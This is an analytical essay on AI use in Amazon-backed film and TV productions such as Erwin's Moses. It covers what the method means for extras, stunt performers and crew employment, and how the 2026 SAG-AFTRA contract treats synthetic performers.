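Erwin said at NATPE that 600 people worked on the series, and Gunn thought it was about 700. Neither said how many of them were extras or stunt performers. Erwin told television executives that AI was faster and cheaper, while Gunn, speaking at a convention for fans of biblical drama, talked about handmade props, "real beards, real hair, real sweat" and locations where the wind blew through the windows. Both descriptions can be accurate, because the series filmed real performers and used AI to add more.

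### Moses in a week

Erwin's next production for Amazon needed far fewer people. *The Old Stories: Moses*, a three-part companion to *House of David*, came out in May 2026 with Ben Kingsley as Moses. Erwin had the idea over Christmas, wrote the script in January and made a four-minute trailer entirely with AI. Amazon approved the series that same month. Kingsley was free only briefly, so Erwin shot all three episodes in one week on a Los Angeles soundstage, with a crew of about 100. He estimated that the preparation alone would once have taken six months.

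The production filmed actors in front of an LED wall, a giant video screen that showed the desert or the palace behind them. Amazon, which has such a wall on its studio lot in Culver City, says actors can see and react to the setting, which they can't do with a green screen. Disney's *The Mandalorian* made the technique famous in 2019, when designers spent months building each digital landscape before the shoot. Erwin said that with AI his team could make one in three or four days and change it during filming.

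For the parting of the Red Sea, the team typed descriptions into video generators from the Chinese company Kling AI and the Californian company Luma. They tried 18 versions and had the waves they needed in under an hour. Kingsley then reacted to a tidal wave on a screen that surrounded him. Editors and AI artists received the footage within minutes and could show the cast nearly finished scenes while everyone was still on set.

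In the palace hallway where Moses meets the Pharaoh, the crew stacked cardboard boxes to stand in for columns. They later "reskinned" the boxes with AI, which kept the position and rough shape of each column but replaced its surface with carved stone. The set had room for 20 extras, and AI added hundreds more people. Erwin also used AI to make Kingsley look younger in scenes from Moses's early life.

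The Algemeiner's *Behind-the-Scenes Reel of Ridley Scott’s Moses Epic Shows Scenes Using 4000 Extras* covers the making of *Exodus: Gods and Kings*, an older film about the same story in which Kingsley also appeared. According to the reel, the production had at least 700 crew members and 4,000 extras, whom effects artists would turn into 20,000. Scott's team planned to multiply its crowd by five, while Erwin multiplied his by at least ten, starting from a group small enough to fit in a minibus. The comparison is inexact, since Scott was making a cinema epic and Erwin a three-part special, but it shows that enlarging a crowd by computer used to leave thousands of people with work.

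Erwin now sells the method to others as chief executive of Innovative Dreams, a production services company that Luma (2026) and Wonder Project announced on 16 April 2026. The company has a stage in Manhattan Beach, near Los Angeles. It will work for outside studios "across a wide range of genres and budget levels" and plans to train filmmakers. Amazon Web Services backs the company and supplies its computing, and has also invested in Luma. Erwin therefore has a business interest in defending AI production, and Amazon gains from the method as a studio, a cloud supplier and an investor.

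### Where Erwin draws the line

Erwin told the Miami Herald that "the line in the sand for me is replacing an actor" and that he did not want to be in the industry if he could not work with actors. He said Kingsley's performance was off limits to AI because faces and their tiny expressions are so intricate.

The backers of Innovative Dreams make the same commitment. Samira Panah Bakhtiar, an executive at Amazon Web Services, said in the launch announcement that AI could expand what filmmakers do "without replacing the human performance and artistry that make stories resonate". Luma went further, claiming in shots' *How LUMA’s sweet dreams were made from this* that its method gives human actors "more opportunities".

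So far, the limit appears to protect a leading actor fairly well. Kingsley spoke the lines, made the expressions and influenced the character's design. Erwin had imagined the character bald, but Kingsley's suggestions led to weathered hair and a moustache. The de-aging complicates Erwin's claim that the face is "always real", because viewers of those scenes see a face that Kingsley no longer has. But Erwin seems to mean that the movement and feeling come from the actor, and the published accounts don't contradict that.

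When the Miami Herald asked Erwin about the background actors who lose work to AI crowds, he said the question rested on the wrong comparison, because *Moses* "would have never been made otherwise". He did not say that his limit covered background actors.

He may well be right about this one production. Kingsley had little time, and six months of preparation was impossible. Without AI, the 20 extras in the palace would probably have lost their week's work too, and nobody would have hired the hundreds. But a producer can say the same of any low-budget production, and an outsider can't check it.

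The defence also weakens as the method spreads. Innovative Dreams wants customers at every budget level, and some of them will be making series that a studio would have paid for anyway. Productions set in the ancient world still employ crowds. The New Zealand Film Commission says the recent gladiator drama *Spartacus: House of Ashur* gave local extras thousands of days of paid work and brought hundreds of people together for its arena scenes. If the makers of a series like that switched to Erwin's method, extras would lose work. Erwin argues more broadly that cheaper productions create more jobs overall, but those jobs may not go to extras.

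Justine Bateman told Wired that AI might make sense in a business short of actors or writers, but "we have more workers than we have jobs". She was talking about AI in film generally, not *Moses*. Her objection still answers Erwin's argument, because it shifts attention from one production to the people who were already looking for work.

Whether the limit covers stunt performers depends on the work they do. A stunt double who fights as David contributes to the lead actor's performance, so replacing that person with software would come close to what Erwin says he will not do. A soldier who falls off a horse in the distance is not a character viewers follow. In Erwin's comparison with puppetry, that soldier is part of the digital world around the actor, which Erwin has said openly that he generates. *House of David* hired people for both kinds of work, but Erwin has not promised to keep hiring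 them for the anonymous kind.

### The stunt performers' case

Stunt performers described their fears most fully during the 2023 strikes, when the news agency AFP interviewed Freddy Bouciegues, a stunt coordinator on *Terminator: Dark Fate*. The interview, in Arab News' *Rise of the machines* (2023), covers three complaints.

Studios were requiring stunt performers and extras to stand for 3D body scans on set, often without explaining how they would use the images. In Michigan Public's *Movie extras worry they'll be replaced by AI* (2023), Alexandria Rubalcaba said that she and other background actors had their faces and bodies scanned on Disney's *WandaVision*.

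Actors continued to complain about scans after the 2023 contract. In October 2025 Olivia Williams, who starred in *Dune: Prophecy*, said that productions regularly pressured her and other actors into scans with few guarantees about the data. *Actors demand control of body scan data amid growing fears over AI* (Savage, 2025) reported that she proposed something like a nudity rider, the contract attachment that sets out what an actor has agreed to show. A stunt performer hired for two days has less power to refuse a scan than a well-known actor with a speaking part. None of these cases involved Amazon, and the published accounts of Erwin's two series do not mention scans.

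Scanning may also become less important. A technology executive at a scanning company told Scientific American that advances in AI had already made some scans unnecessary. Skipping the scan would spare performers an unpleasant hour among the cameras, but it would also mean that producers no longer had to ask for their cooperation.

Bouciegues mainly feared for the performers he called "nondescript", such as pedestrians who leap out of the way in a car chase. He imagined a producer deciding not to bring in ten of them and adding them later with effects and AI. "Now those guys are out of the job," he said. Erwin did something very close to this with extras in *Moses*. There is less evidence about stunt performers. *House of David* used AI to generate battle scenes and enlarge crowds, so some of the generated soldiers presumably fight and fall, but the producers have not said how many stunt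 performers they would otherwise have hired.

The director Neill Blomkamp, whom AFP also interviewed, expected faster change. He thought that within six to twelve months AI might generate realistic crashes from a director's instructions, and that film-makers would then "get rid of stunts". Twenty months later Gunn and Erwin were in the quarry with horses and a stunt team, so his prediction was too early, at least for this production. But by February 2026 anyone with access to Seedance could generate a video of Brad Pitt fighting Tom Cruise, the kind of scene that has long given stunt doubles work.

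AI can also help stunt performers. Effects companies use it to put a star's face on a stunt double, Scientific American reported, and that technique still needs someone to do the stunt. Bouciegues hoped for a mix of people, effects and AI in sequences too dangerous to perform the old way. He expected the job to get "smaller and more precise", not to disappear.

His third argument was that audiences can tell when stunts are real. He said real stunts affect viewers, even if only subconsciously, and cited Cruise's films as proof. One review of *Moses* offers limited support for this. In Religion Unplugged's *‘The Old Stories*, film-maker and critic Joseph Holmes complained that the AI was obvious in too many moments. He wrote that real extras would have made him briefly feel a connection to "a real soul", and that one of Erwin's shots reminded him of a screensaver.

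Holmes only partly supports Bouciegues, because he was bothered most by often being unable to tell which people were real. He kept trying to work it out, and by the time he had decided, the moment was over. He concluded that the heavy use of AI sacrificed the performances that Erwin had promised to protect. If Holmes is right, Erwin cannot keep that promise just by leaving Kingsley's face alone, because the generated people around an actor change how viewers see the actor.

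This is one review, by a critic who knew about the AI before he watched, and *House of David* has been popular. Wonder Project reported more than half a million subscriptions to its channel in the first three weeks of season 2, which had several hundred AI shots. Those viewers may have noticed the AI and not minded. Stunt performers would be unwise to base their case on audiences being able to spot AI, because the generators keep improving and the performers lose the same work whether or not anyone notices.

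No stunt performer or stunt association seems to have commented publicly on *House of David* or *Moses* in 2025 or 2026, although one may have commented on social media or in a members' bulletin. Those who worked on the battles are best placed to judge them, but they may hope for work on a third season. The stunt performers' case against Amazon is therefore largely an inference from what they said about other studios.

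### A crowd that copies nobody

The battles filmed in Greece are a poor test of the American union's rules, because local extras there probably did not work under its contract. *Moses* is a better test because it was probably a union production, given that Erwin shot it in Los Angeles with well-known actors. He finished filming before the 2023 contract expired.

The Miami Herald did not explain how the team made the hundreds of additional people in the palace. If artists copied the 20 extras on set, the replica rules applied, including the rule against using copies to avoid hiring extras. Erwin could answer that the set held only 20 people and that without AI there would have been no series. The first answer is rather circular, because a producer who knows that software will fill the hall has no reason to build a bigger one.

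If the software invented the crowd, the rule on synthetic performers comes closest to covering it. An invented courtier in Pharaoh's palace fits Fortune's (2026) description of characters that "do not correspond to real people", but it is unclear whether a figure in a crowd counts as a performer. There is no public record of whether anyone gave notice for *Moses*.

So the rules probably cover a crowd invented by AI, but only as a matter between the union and the studio. Outside the contract, the law would not help much either if an extra recognised their own face among the courtiers. Actors can trademark their voice and likeness, but those in minor roles may not be able to get this protection, according to Duke University's overview of AI in film. A studio could also use Erwin's main defence in the bargaining, arguing that it owes nothing for jobs that would never have existed.

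The 2026 contract requires more of producers, who must show that a synthetic performer brings "significant additional value". Danger is an obvious justification. According to comments on the new rule quoted by TheWrap, producers have defended using synthetic performers partly by saying that a scene is impossible for a human, "even a stunt performer". Stunt performers might worry about that argument, because doing dangerous things is their job. If danger alone were enough, producers could use synthetic performers for most stunt work.

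But the producer must also show that the synthetic performer is worth significantly more than a digital replica of a union member. For a fall from a horse, a replica avoids injury just as well as an invented soldier. On a strict reading, a producer worried about injuries should therefore license a stunt performer's replica, with consent and payment, before inventing anyone. For a single rider in close-up, that might preserve a stunt performer's fee. For an army of 10,000, the producer would reply that nobody can license that many replicas. The contract does not settle the argument because it leaves the wording of this requirement undefined.

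## Would cheaper productions mean more jobs?

Amazon agrees with Erwin that cheaper productions would create more jobs overall. Albert Cheng made the case most fully in *Amazon's AI boss on the primacy of humans in a changing Hollywood* (Masunaga, 2026), an interview for a Los Angeles Times newsletter in early June 2026. Masunaga asked him about productions that employ crews of more than 100 people but would once have had much larger ones. "You may have smaller crews, but we'll do more of them," he said, meaning more productions.

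He argues that Prime Video needs more original programmes to keep viewers around the world watching. He thinks AI could cut the cost of a show to half of what it is now, or to "almost a fifth". Amazon would then spend the same money on more shows. Each crew would finish sooner, but jobs would come up more often and "job totals" would rise.

A studio that can afford only ten series a year will tend to pick ten safe ones. If each costs half as much, it can also back an unknown writer or a strange idea, and a few of those shows may employ people for years. Cheng said that experienced people become "even more valuable" once they have the tools. He also said that AI can't make decisions, so every additional show would need people.

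Erwin told the Miami Herald that the greater threat to jobs is how expensive productions have become and how long they take. When studios turn down a series because of its price, nobody works on it. He estimates that his methods are three to five times faster, at less than 30 percent of the cost, and calls them an "antidote to the job loss problem". If he is right that *Moses* could not have been made without AI, all the jobs on it were additional.

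### The break-even point

Cheng's premise that Amazon would spend "the same amount of money" makes it possible to test his conclusion with a short calculation. The useful unit is the crew-week, one person working for one week. Let *k* be the new cost of a show as a fraction of the old cost, and *r* the crew-weeks it needs as a fraction of the old number. A fixed budget then pays for 1/*k* times as many shows, and

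total work after = total work before × (*r* ÷ *k*).

Total work grows only if each show keeps a larger share of its former crew-weeks than of its former cost. A show whose cost halves must keep more than half of its crew-weeks, and one whose cost drops to a fifth must keep more than a fifth.

All the numbers in this table are invented. The studio has $100 million a year and pays everyone $2,500 a week.

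| Case | Cost per show | Shows | Crew-weeks per show | Total crew-weeks | Wages as share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $10m | 10 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| Half the cost, break-even | $5m | 20 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| Half the cost, larger crew cut | $5m | 20 | 800 | 16,000 | 40% |
| A fifth of the cost, break-even | $2m | 50 | 400 | 20,000 | 50% |
| A fifth of the cost, larger crew cut | $2m | 50 | 300 | 15,000 | 37.5% |
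| A fifth of the cost, smaller crew cut | $2m | 50 | 500 | 25,000 | 62.5% |

If a studio's total budget and weekly pay stay the same, the total amount of work depends only on the share of the budget spent on wages. Fifty shows provide no more work than ten if the studio spends the same total on wages.

So the dispute depends on which costs AI cuts, and Cheng gave no breakdown. A production shot entirely on a soundstage saves on flights, hotels and location fees. If most of the savings came from those, wages would make up a larger share of the remaining budget and Cheng would be right. But the same production may also save on set builders, drivers, extras and effects artists, and those costs are mostly wages.

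Erwin's own productions give mixed evidence. The Miami Herald reported that *Moses*, which a crew of 100 filmed in one week, would traditionally have taken months to shoot. If that meant eight weeks with a crew of the same size, for example, filming *Moses* took an eighth of the traditional crew-weeks. That is well below the 30 percent needed to keep the total amount of work the same at Erwin's estimate of the cost. Preparation and effects work would have to make up the difference, but Erwin says he shortened the preparation too.

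*House of David* seems to support his argument better. If an episode cost $5 million where studios expected $12 million to $15 million, the break-even point is between 33 and 42 percent. Erwin counted about 600 people on the series, so total work would have fallen only if a conventional version had employed more than roughly 1,440 to 1,800 people for the same length of time. That is a large crew even for an epic. But a headcount doesn't show how many weeks each person worked, and these figures come from the people who made the series.

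If cheap shows make money, Amazon might increase its budget for them. In the invented case where total work fell to 16,000 crew-weeks, a budget 25 percent larger would bring it back to 20,000. Amazon could instead make only fifteen half-price shows and keep the remaining $25 million. Total work would then drop by a quarter even if every show was at the break-even point.

People will also watch only so much. The number of streaming series made in the United States rose from 260 in 2019 to 539 in 2022, then fell to 414 in 2025, according to *LA Film Industry Faces Crisis* (Hall, 2026). High costs may explain much of that decline, as Cheng would argue. But cheaper production would not help much if the companies had made more series than they could find viewers for.

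### More jobs, less work

Cheng predicted more jobs in total, reasoning that the "turnover rate of the available jobs is much faster". That total counts hirings, so someone who works on two short productions in a row has had two jobs, even if together they lasted less time than one job did before.

At the invented studio, the number of jobs rises even though the total amount of work falls. Before AI, each of its ten shows hires 100 people for 20 weeks, which makes 1,000 jobs and 20,000 weeks of work. After costs fall to a fifth of what they were, each of its fifty shows hires 60 people for five weeks. The studio now offers 3,000 jobs but only 15,000 weeks of work, so it could truthfully announce that it had tripled the number of jobs while providing a quarter less work.

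If 500 people share that work equally, each of them used to have two jobs a year and 40 weeks' pay. Now each has to find six jobs a year and gets 30 weeks' pay. Monthly payroll statistics would be less misleading, because they count the people on a payroll at a given time. At this studio, the average number of people working each week would fall from about 385 to 288.

The difference matters especially for health insurance, which in the United States usually comes with a job. Film workers change employers too often for that, so they generally rely on plans run jointly by the unions and the employers. The actors' and writers' plans generally require a minimum amount of earnings from covered work over a year, while the main plan for crews counts hours. For example, a performer who earns $30,000 a year would qualify for a plan with a minimum of $27,000 (both figures are invented). If the performer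 lost a quarter of that work at the same rate of pay, earnings would drop to $22,500 and the performer would lose the insurance entirely, even if the remaining work was spread over more jobs.

### What the money would have bought instead

Erwin's claim about *Moses* is true in a narrow sense if no studio would have paid for a conventional version. Even then, the series did not necessarily add jobs overall, because Amazon might otherwise have spent the money on another production, such as a courtroom drama with ordinary sets and no generated crowds. The jobs on *Moses* would then have replaced jobs on the drama, and the net effect would again depend on which production employed more people per dollar.

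His claim is more plausible if the low price persuaded Amazon to spend money it would otherwise have kept. That is possible, since Amazon approved *Moses* within weeks and a cheap special may not have had to compete with the big series for money. Knowing for sure would require seeing Amazon's programme budgets.

Amazon's record on films suggests that larger budgets do not necessarily lead to more productions. Amazon (2026) reported in November that it will have released 133 films between 2022 and 2026, at a cost of $5.22 billion. Amazon and MGM together released 122 in the previous five years for $2.6 billion. Spending doubled, but the number of films rose by only 9 percent, and the average cost of a film went from about $21 million to $39 million. Cheng could cite this as proof that costs badly need to come down. A sceptic could reply that when Amazon had twice the money, it chose mainly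 to make more expensive films.

### Bringing work back to Los Angeles

Cheng also hopes that AI will bring productions home. If the software can supply the scenery, he told Masunaga, a production can stay on a soundstage and "we don't need to go to London". *House of David* offers some support for this, having moved part of its second season from Greece to a stage in Los Angeles. According to the Miami Herald's summary of his position, Erwin thinks at least some outsourced production jobs will return to California while other positions disappear.

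Los Angeles has work to win back. The number of television releases shot there fell from 105 in 2023 to 77 in 2024, while the British figure rose from 22 to 39, according to TheWrap's *Scripted Los Angeles Film and TV Production Dropped 14% in 2024*. Hall describes a Los Angeles County study from November 2026 that attributes more than three quarters of the fall in the county's film production to lost market share. The county gained share only in wide-release films costing less than $20 million, from 8.3 percent in 2019–2021 to 12.3 percent in 2022–2025. This fits Cheng's argument fairly well, because cheap productions already seem to be the ones Los Angeles can keep.

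But London also has soundstages, and productions go there partly for tax relief, which AI can't provide. Cheng evidently knows this, because he also wants California to extend its production incentives to AI-assisted work. When Masunaga asked whether Amazon had raised the idea with officials, Cheng said it had been talking to "a number of bodies" and added, "The question is, who's going to take the ball?"

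California already gives film and television productions a tax credit, and the legislature raised the cap from $330 million to $750 million. There is good evidence that such credits affect where productions film. In the third quarter of 2026, productions with the credit had 505 shoot days on location in the Los Angeles area, up from 242 a year earlier, according to MyNewsLA's *On-Location Filming in LA Drops 4.8%* (2026). The CBS drama *Tracker* moved to the area from British Columbia, and its showrunner, Elwood Reid, said the credit made the move possible.

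Total location filming still fell by 4.8 percent. *Los Angeles On-Location Filming Drops Again by 4.8% in Q3* (Fuster, 2026) concluded that the larger credit had only softened the decline, at a time when spending on production was falling internationally. *President Trump says ‘Hollywood is dead.’* (Bushman, 2026) quoted film workers interviewed a year after the increase, who used phrases such as "a dying industry" and "incredibly uncertain". The filming figures cover only location shoots, so if Amazon moved a series from a Los Angeles street to a Los Angeles soundstage, the number of shoot days counted would drop even if the crew worked just as long.

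Cheng didn't say how an AI incentive would work, and its effect on jobs would depend on the details. A credit based on local wages would reward a studio for hiring people, but one based on all spending would also pay for computing, so the state could end up subsidising the replacement of its own film workers. Because the programme has a cap, money for AI-assisted series might leave less for conventional ones with larger crews. Editors and sound designers wanted a different extension, a credit for post-production, and a bill to create one was on Governor Gavin Newsom's desk in September 2026, according to *Hollywood editors are hurting. Can a new tax credit change things?* (Guzman-Lopez, 2026).

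If Los Angeles gains jobs, other places may lose them. When part of *House of David* moved to California, somebody in Greece presumably lost work. Studios have long sent rotoscoping to India and other countries with lower wages, where workers trace figures frame by frame so that artists can cut them out of the background. If software takes over the tracing and an artist in Burbank checks the result, California gains one job and the overseas company may lose several.

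### Employment fell before the tools arrived

Both sides cite the collapse in Hollywood employment. Erwin presents AI as the remedy, while a columnist at The Ankler counts 41,000 jobs lost in Los Angeles County in three years and calls the change "subtraction by machine". The timing of those losses gives little support for blaming AI.

Film and sound recording jobs in the county fell by about a third, from an annual average of 149,900 in 2022 to 101,100 in 2025, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *All Employees* (2026). Roughly four fifths of that loss had happened by 2023, when the average was 109,800. The official counts leave out people on strike, which explains part of the 2023 drop, but the 2024 figure was no better. The county's own study uses a narrower count of private payroll jobs and gives 92,454 for 2025, down 36.3 percent from the peak.

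Film and video production in the United States employed 289,100 people in October 2022, 196,600 in January 2025 and 185,200 in February 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Picture this* (2026). Almost nine tenths of the loss came before 2025, when *House of David* first appeared and Amazon started its AI Studio. Duke University's overview of AI in film gives about the same percentage drop for Los Angeles over the same months, so it seems to use the national figures by mistake.

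The starting point also makes the fall look steeper. Employment fell 36 percent between October 2022, the peak of the streaming boom, and February 2026. It fell about 24 percent from its level of 244,800 in February 2020, just before the pandemic.

Hours fell as well as jobs. The Washington Times (2026), citing a Wall Street Journal report, reported that hours for behind-the-camera workers had fallen 36 percent since 2022. Shoot days in Los Angeles fell from 36,792 in 2022 to 19,694 in 2025.

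AI may still have contributed to the most recent losses. Los Angeles County lost another 8,500 film and sound jobs between 2024 and 2025, and some studios were using AI by then. But the monthly figures vary too much to show the effect of a few productions. The California Employment Development Department's *Los Angeles-Long Beach-Glendale Metropolitan Division* (2026) put the county's loss over the year to April 2026 at 2,200 jobs. According to People Matters, the department's figure for the year to May was 6,700, about three times as many. The official count also leaves out the self-employed, who do a good deal of the work in film.

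The county's data are another reason not to assume that more shows mean more jobs. Los Angeles's share of American streaming series fell from 34.6 percent in 2019 to 23.6 percent in 2025, but the number of series made there rose from about 90 to about 98. Over the same period, total film and television employment in the county fell by 21.3 percent. Films and other kinds of television explain part of the difference, and seasons may also have become shorter.

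### What visual effects workers report

Visual effects is a good place to look for *r*, the amount of work left in each production, because many of the tools do tasks that effects artists used to do by hand. For *The limits of disruption*, Narayan, Nairn and colleagues interviewed twelve artists with credits on Hollywood productions, for between half an hour and an hour each, and analysed 26 news articles from the first half of 2025. They labelled passages by topic and grouped the labels into themes. This method can show how people experience a change but can't measure how common it is.

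They found little sign that AI had replaced whole jobs. One junior artist had heard that juniors would no longer need to trace figures by hand, but that artist and another junior were still doing it. A senior artist said AI could do about 75 percent of a tracing task, with a skilled person finishing the rest. Artists also complained that generated characters changed from shot to shot, and that they couldn't adjust one part of a generated picture without regenerating all of it.

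AI made more work at one studio. The owner used generated images to win a client's initial approval, and artists then had to rebuild everything with standard software. The owner did find AI useful for deciding how to approach a shot before taking an artist off another task. Senior people were generally more likely than juniors to see such benefits, which fits Cheng's remark about experience.

In one of the news articles, Christopher Nichols of Chaos, which sells effects software, made a prediction very close to Cheng's, expecting "fewer artists per project but more projects in general". Narayan and colleagues did not test that prediction, but they warned that such claims may confuse access to the tools with access to paid work, since a professional production still needs people who know how to fit their work with everyone else's.

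The study is reassuring mainly about the period it covers. Its participants rarely saw generated images in finished shots, but by the time it appeared in mid-2026, Amazon had put several hundred AI shots on Prime Video. The researchers also had trouble finding volunteers, because many artists were too frustrated with the state of the industry to take part. Industry professionals cited by People Matters were much bleaker, saying that AI was replacing entire layers of work in animation, including storyboarding and post-production clean-up. Some creators reported savings of up to 90 percent on animation projects. Those reports are also anecdotal, but if they are typical, then even if a studio made ten times as many animated productions, total work would grow only if each production kept more than a tenth of the crew-weeks it used to need.

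### Where the savings could go

Workers reply to Cheng that nothing obliges Amazon to spend its savings on more workers. The Ankler's columnist wrote that media moguls are "dreaming of smaller payrolls", which is a guess about their motives. Cheng told Masunaga that the aim is to make more shows with the same money. Even if Amazon does so, total wages might not rise, because some of that money would have to go to computing.

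Amazon's AI production platform, Project Nara, runs on Amazon Web Services. When Amazon MGM Studios replaces a week of an effects artist's work with computing, much of the money therefore stays inside Amazon, whereas another studio would pay an outside supplier. Some of the money covers electricity and chips, and some may go to the outside companies that supply the AI models, but Amazon still has a stronger reason than its rivals to choose computing over wages when the two cost the same.

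In the November article, Amazon described the $5.22 billion as money paid to actors, carpenters, camera operators and everyone else who works on a film, and presented the doubling of production costs as a doubling of investment in cast and crew. But budgets also pay for equipment and travel, and the comparison will become less accurate as computing takes a larger share. By Amazon's measure, cutting the cost of a show to a fifth would also cut the investment in its cast and crew by four fifths.

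### The figures that would settle it

Amazon could resolve most of this dispute by publishing three numbers for each year since 2022: how many productions it made, how many crew-weeks they used and how much they paid in wages. The crew-weeks would have to include work at outside effects companies, because otherwise Amazon could cut contractors and still appear to protect jobs. The wage figures should list stars separately, because one actor's fee can offset the lost wages of a hundred extras. A breakdown by occupation and country would show whether Los Angeles had gained work or only replaced set builders with AI artists.

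If productions and crew-weeks both rose, Cheng would have been right. If total wages held steady but crew-weeks fell, a smaller group of specialists would be earning more while others lost work. Because production has been shrinking across the industry, a fair test would also compare Amazon's AI-assisted shows with its conventional ones from the same years.

Production accountants already record most of these figures. Employers also report hours or earnings to the union health and pension plans, so if Amazon published the figures, the plans could check some of them. California could require the same figures from any AI-assisted production that applies for a tax credit. Cheng's interview includes none of them, and Amazon's November article gives only the number of films and their total cost.

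## The 2026 contracts of the actors and writers

The actors and writers settled with the studios in spring 2026 without striking. Their new contracts last four years instead of the usual three, so the contracts' AI rules will apply to whatever Amazon's AI Studio makes with union members until mid-2030.

### From February to June

SAG-AFTRA's talks opened on 9 February and stopped on 15 March, according to AMPTP's *Deal Now Goes to SAG-AFTRA National Board for Review* (2026). The studios then turned to the writers. The WGA had already published its demands, which 97 percent of its members supported. On AI, it asked simply to "expand" the 2023 protections, according to Davies in *SAG-AFTRA extends contract negotiations as WGA finalizes demands*.

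The writers reached a deal on 4 April, nearly a month before their old contract expired, and ratified it on 24 April. The actors resumed talks on 27 April and had a tentative agreement on 2 May. Members of the actors' union voted on it from 14 May to 4 June. According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*, 91.42 percent of those who voted were in favour, but turnout was only 19.25 percent.

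There is no public evidence that Amazon's plans influenced the contracts. Neither the published AI terms nor the union leaders' statements about the deals mention the AI Studio. The dates also make much influence unlikely. SAG-AFTRA had been gathering proposals at members' meetings since 2025, according to its *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026), and its board approved the final package around 7 February, three days after the Reuters report. Somebody may have raised Amazon's plans during the negotiations, which both sides kept confidential.

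### The Tilly tax

The union's best-known idea for limiting synthetic performers was the "Tilly tax", named after Tilly Norwood. A producer who used an AI character would pay the union what a member would have earned in the role, and the money would go into a compensation fund, TheWrap reported. Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, explained the idea in late March, while the actors' talks were paused: "We've got to make sure the economic incentives drive work for humans" (Swezey, 2026, *Actors union is bargaining for 'Tilly tax' on AI film characters*).

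Suppose an actor would earn $20,000 for a role and software could generate the character for $2,000 (both figures are invented). Without the tax, the producer would save $18,000 by using the software. The tax would add $20,000, bringing the cost of the synthetic performer to $22,000, slightly more than the actor's pay.

The studios refused. Two studio sources told TheWrap that the payment was a "nonstarter" because synthetic performers were still hypothetical for them, and studios have long resisted writing contract terms for technology not yet in use. This position was slightly awkward for Amazon, which released *Moses*, with its AI-generated palace crowd, the same month. The studios could answer that figures in a crowd aren't performers, and the contract leaves unclear whether they are.

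The union instead got a system in which a producer has to justify each synthetic performer, bargain over it and risk arbitration. The union expects this to discourage producers about as much as the tax would have. That depends on what producers think they could lose. In the invented example, the producer would be sure to owe $20,000 in tax. If the producer sees a one in four chance that the union will take the case to arbitration and win, the award would have to be about $80,000 to be an equal deterrent. The new contract allows an arbitrator to award that much but doesn't require it.

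The tax had its own weakness, since a producer could have paid it and used an AI character without giving any reason. One actor's wages are a small part of an expensive series's budget. Under the system that replaced the tax, even a wealthy producer has to persuade the union or an arbitrator that the AI character is worth having.

### The test for synthetic performers

The union's summary of the deal sets out the AI terms in some detail, and talent agents circulated that part as Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). The contract now uses the word "Synthetic" for a synthetic performer. A character is a Synthetic only if all of the following are true:

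- A producer made it with generative AI.
- It fills a role for which the producer has hired no human performer.
- The producer intends it to look like a real performer, and it clearly does.
- Nobody could recognise it as a particular real performer.
- No human provides its voice.

The producers agreed to "a principle strongly favoring human performances" and agreed that human performers would continue to do the work the contract covers. They also said they "do not intend" to use a Synthetic in a human role that a human would otherwise play, unless it brings "significant additional value" to the production.

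"Do not intend" is weak wording, similar to the statements of belief that Cheng gave Reuters in February, but the union can enforce this commitment. If a producer breaks any of these commitments, the union can take the case to arbitration and ask for more than the wages a human would have earned in the role.

A producer who wants to use a Synthetic must notify the union and then bargain on a strict schedule. Crabtree-Ireland expects the process, including any arbitration, to take about a month. A wait that long costs money if the production has already booked a soundstage and a director.

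The producer must also show that the Synthetic is worth significantly more than a digital replica of a union member. Crabtree-Ireland told TheWrap that this narrows the use of Synthetics "in a very significant way". He sees "very little distinction between the two in terms of capabilities", so a producer will struggle to name something only the Synthetic can do. A real performer has to consent to a replica and gets paid for it.

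But this comparison treats a replica as a kind of human performance. A producer could satisfy the union by licensing a replica of an actor who never comes to the set, but this would not help the driver, make-up artist and stunt double who would have worked with that actor.

The test also applies only to a role that "would otherwise be performed by a human". Jon Erwin has defended *Moses* by saying that nobody would have made the series without AI. On that reasoning, a producer can argue that the test doesn't apply because no human would have had the job. The union would presumably reply that the phrase describes the kind of role, such as a courtier or a soldier, not the finances of one production. The published summary doesn't make clear which reading is right.

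### A synthetic actor who costs less

The contract doesn't define "significant additional value", so a producer could try to argue that a low price counts. For example, a legal drama might have a court clerk who says a few lines in each of six episodes. An actor would cost $30,000, a licensed replica of an actor $24,000, and a Synthetic with a generated voice $3,000 (all invented figures). The producer could notify SAG-AFTRA that it plans to use the Synthetic and give the saving as the only reason.

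The published terms don't explicitly rule this out. They don't mention cost, so the producer can make the argument, though the union would have several good answers.

The value has to be "to the motion picture". Viewers would see the same clerk read the same verdict however the producer made her, so the $27,000 saved on the actor would benefit the producer. The producer might reply that the money paid for a better courtroom set, which does improve the series. But almost every Synthetic saves money that could go toward the set, so accepting that argument would mean the test excluded almost nothing, and arbitrators are generally reluctant to read a clause in a way that makes it pointless.

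The comparison with a replica also weakens the producer's case, because the summary's phrase "what can be done with a Digital Replica" is about what appears on the screen, and a replica could play the clerk equally well. The $21,000 difference in price is mostly the pay and residuals that the performer would have received. The producer would in effect be claiming that not paying a union member adds value to the series, even though both sides signed the contract partly to protect union members' jobs.

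The history of the negotiations could help either side. The union wanted a charge that would cancel out the price advantage of synthetic performers, and the studios refused it. The producer could argue that the studios never gave up the right to save money by using synthetic performers, while the union could argue that it dropped that demand because the studios accepted this test instead.

A saving alone should therefore fail the test, though no arbitrator is on record as having decided such a case. Few producers would admit that saving money was their only reason. A producer who mainly wants to save $27,000 can say that the clerk turns out to be a ghost or has to age forty years in one shot, and some of those reasons will be sincere. Crabtree-Ireland himself mentioned a character who "is itself synthetic" as one that a producer might want AI to play. Arbitrators will find it harder to decide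 cases in which the producer has an artistic reason and would also save money by using a Synthetic.

### Scans, replicas and strikes

The rest of the actors' AI terms mostly repair the replica rules of 2023.

A producer now needs an "articulable business reason" to ask a performer for a scan. This should discourage productions from scanning everyone on set in case the data turns out to be useful. The requirement is easy to meet, though, because a producer can say that the performer's face may be needed on a stunt double. Producers don't have to volunteer the reason when they hire someone, so an extra who wants to know will have to ask, and may worry about seeming difficult. The summary lists no rule against hiring someone else if a performer refuses. Stunt and voice performers' main complaint in 2023 was that producers could do this.

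Producers can now build a replica from ordinary footage of a performance, without scanning the performer. The new contract gives such a replica the same protection as one made in a scanning booth. This protection matters more as the software improves, because the performer might otherwise never learn that the replica existed.

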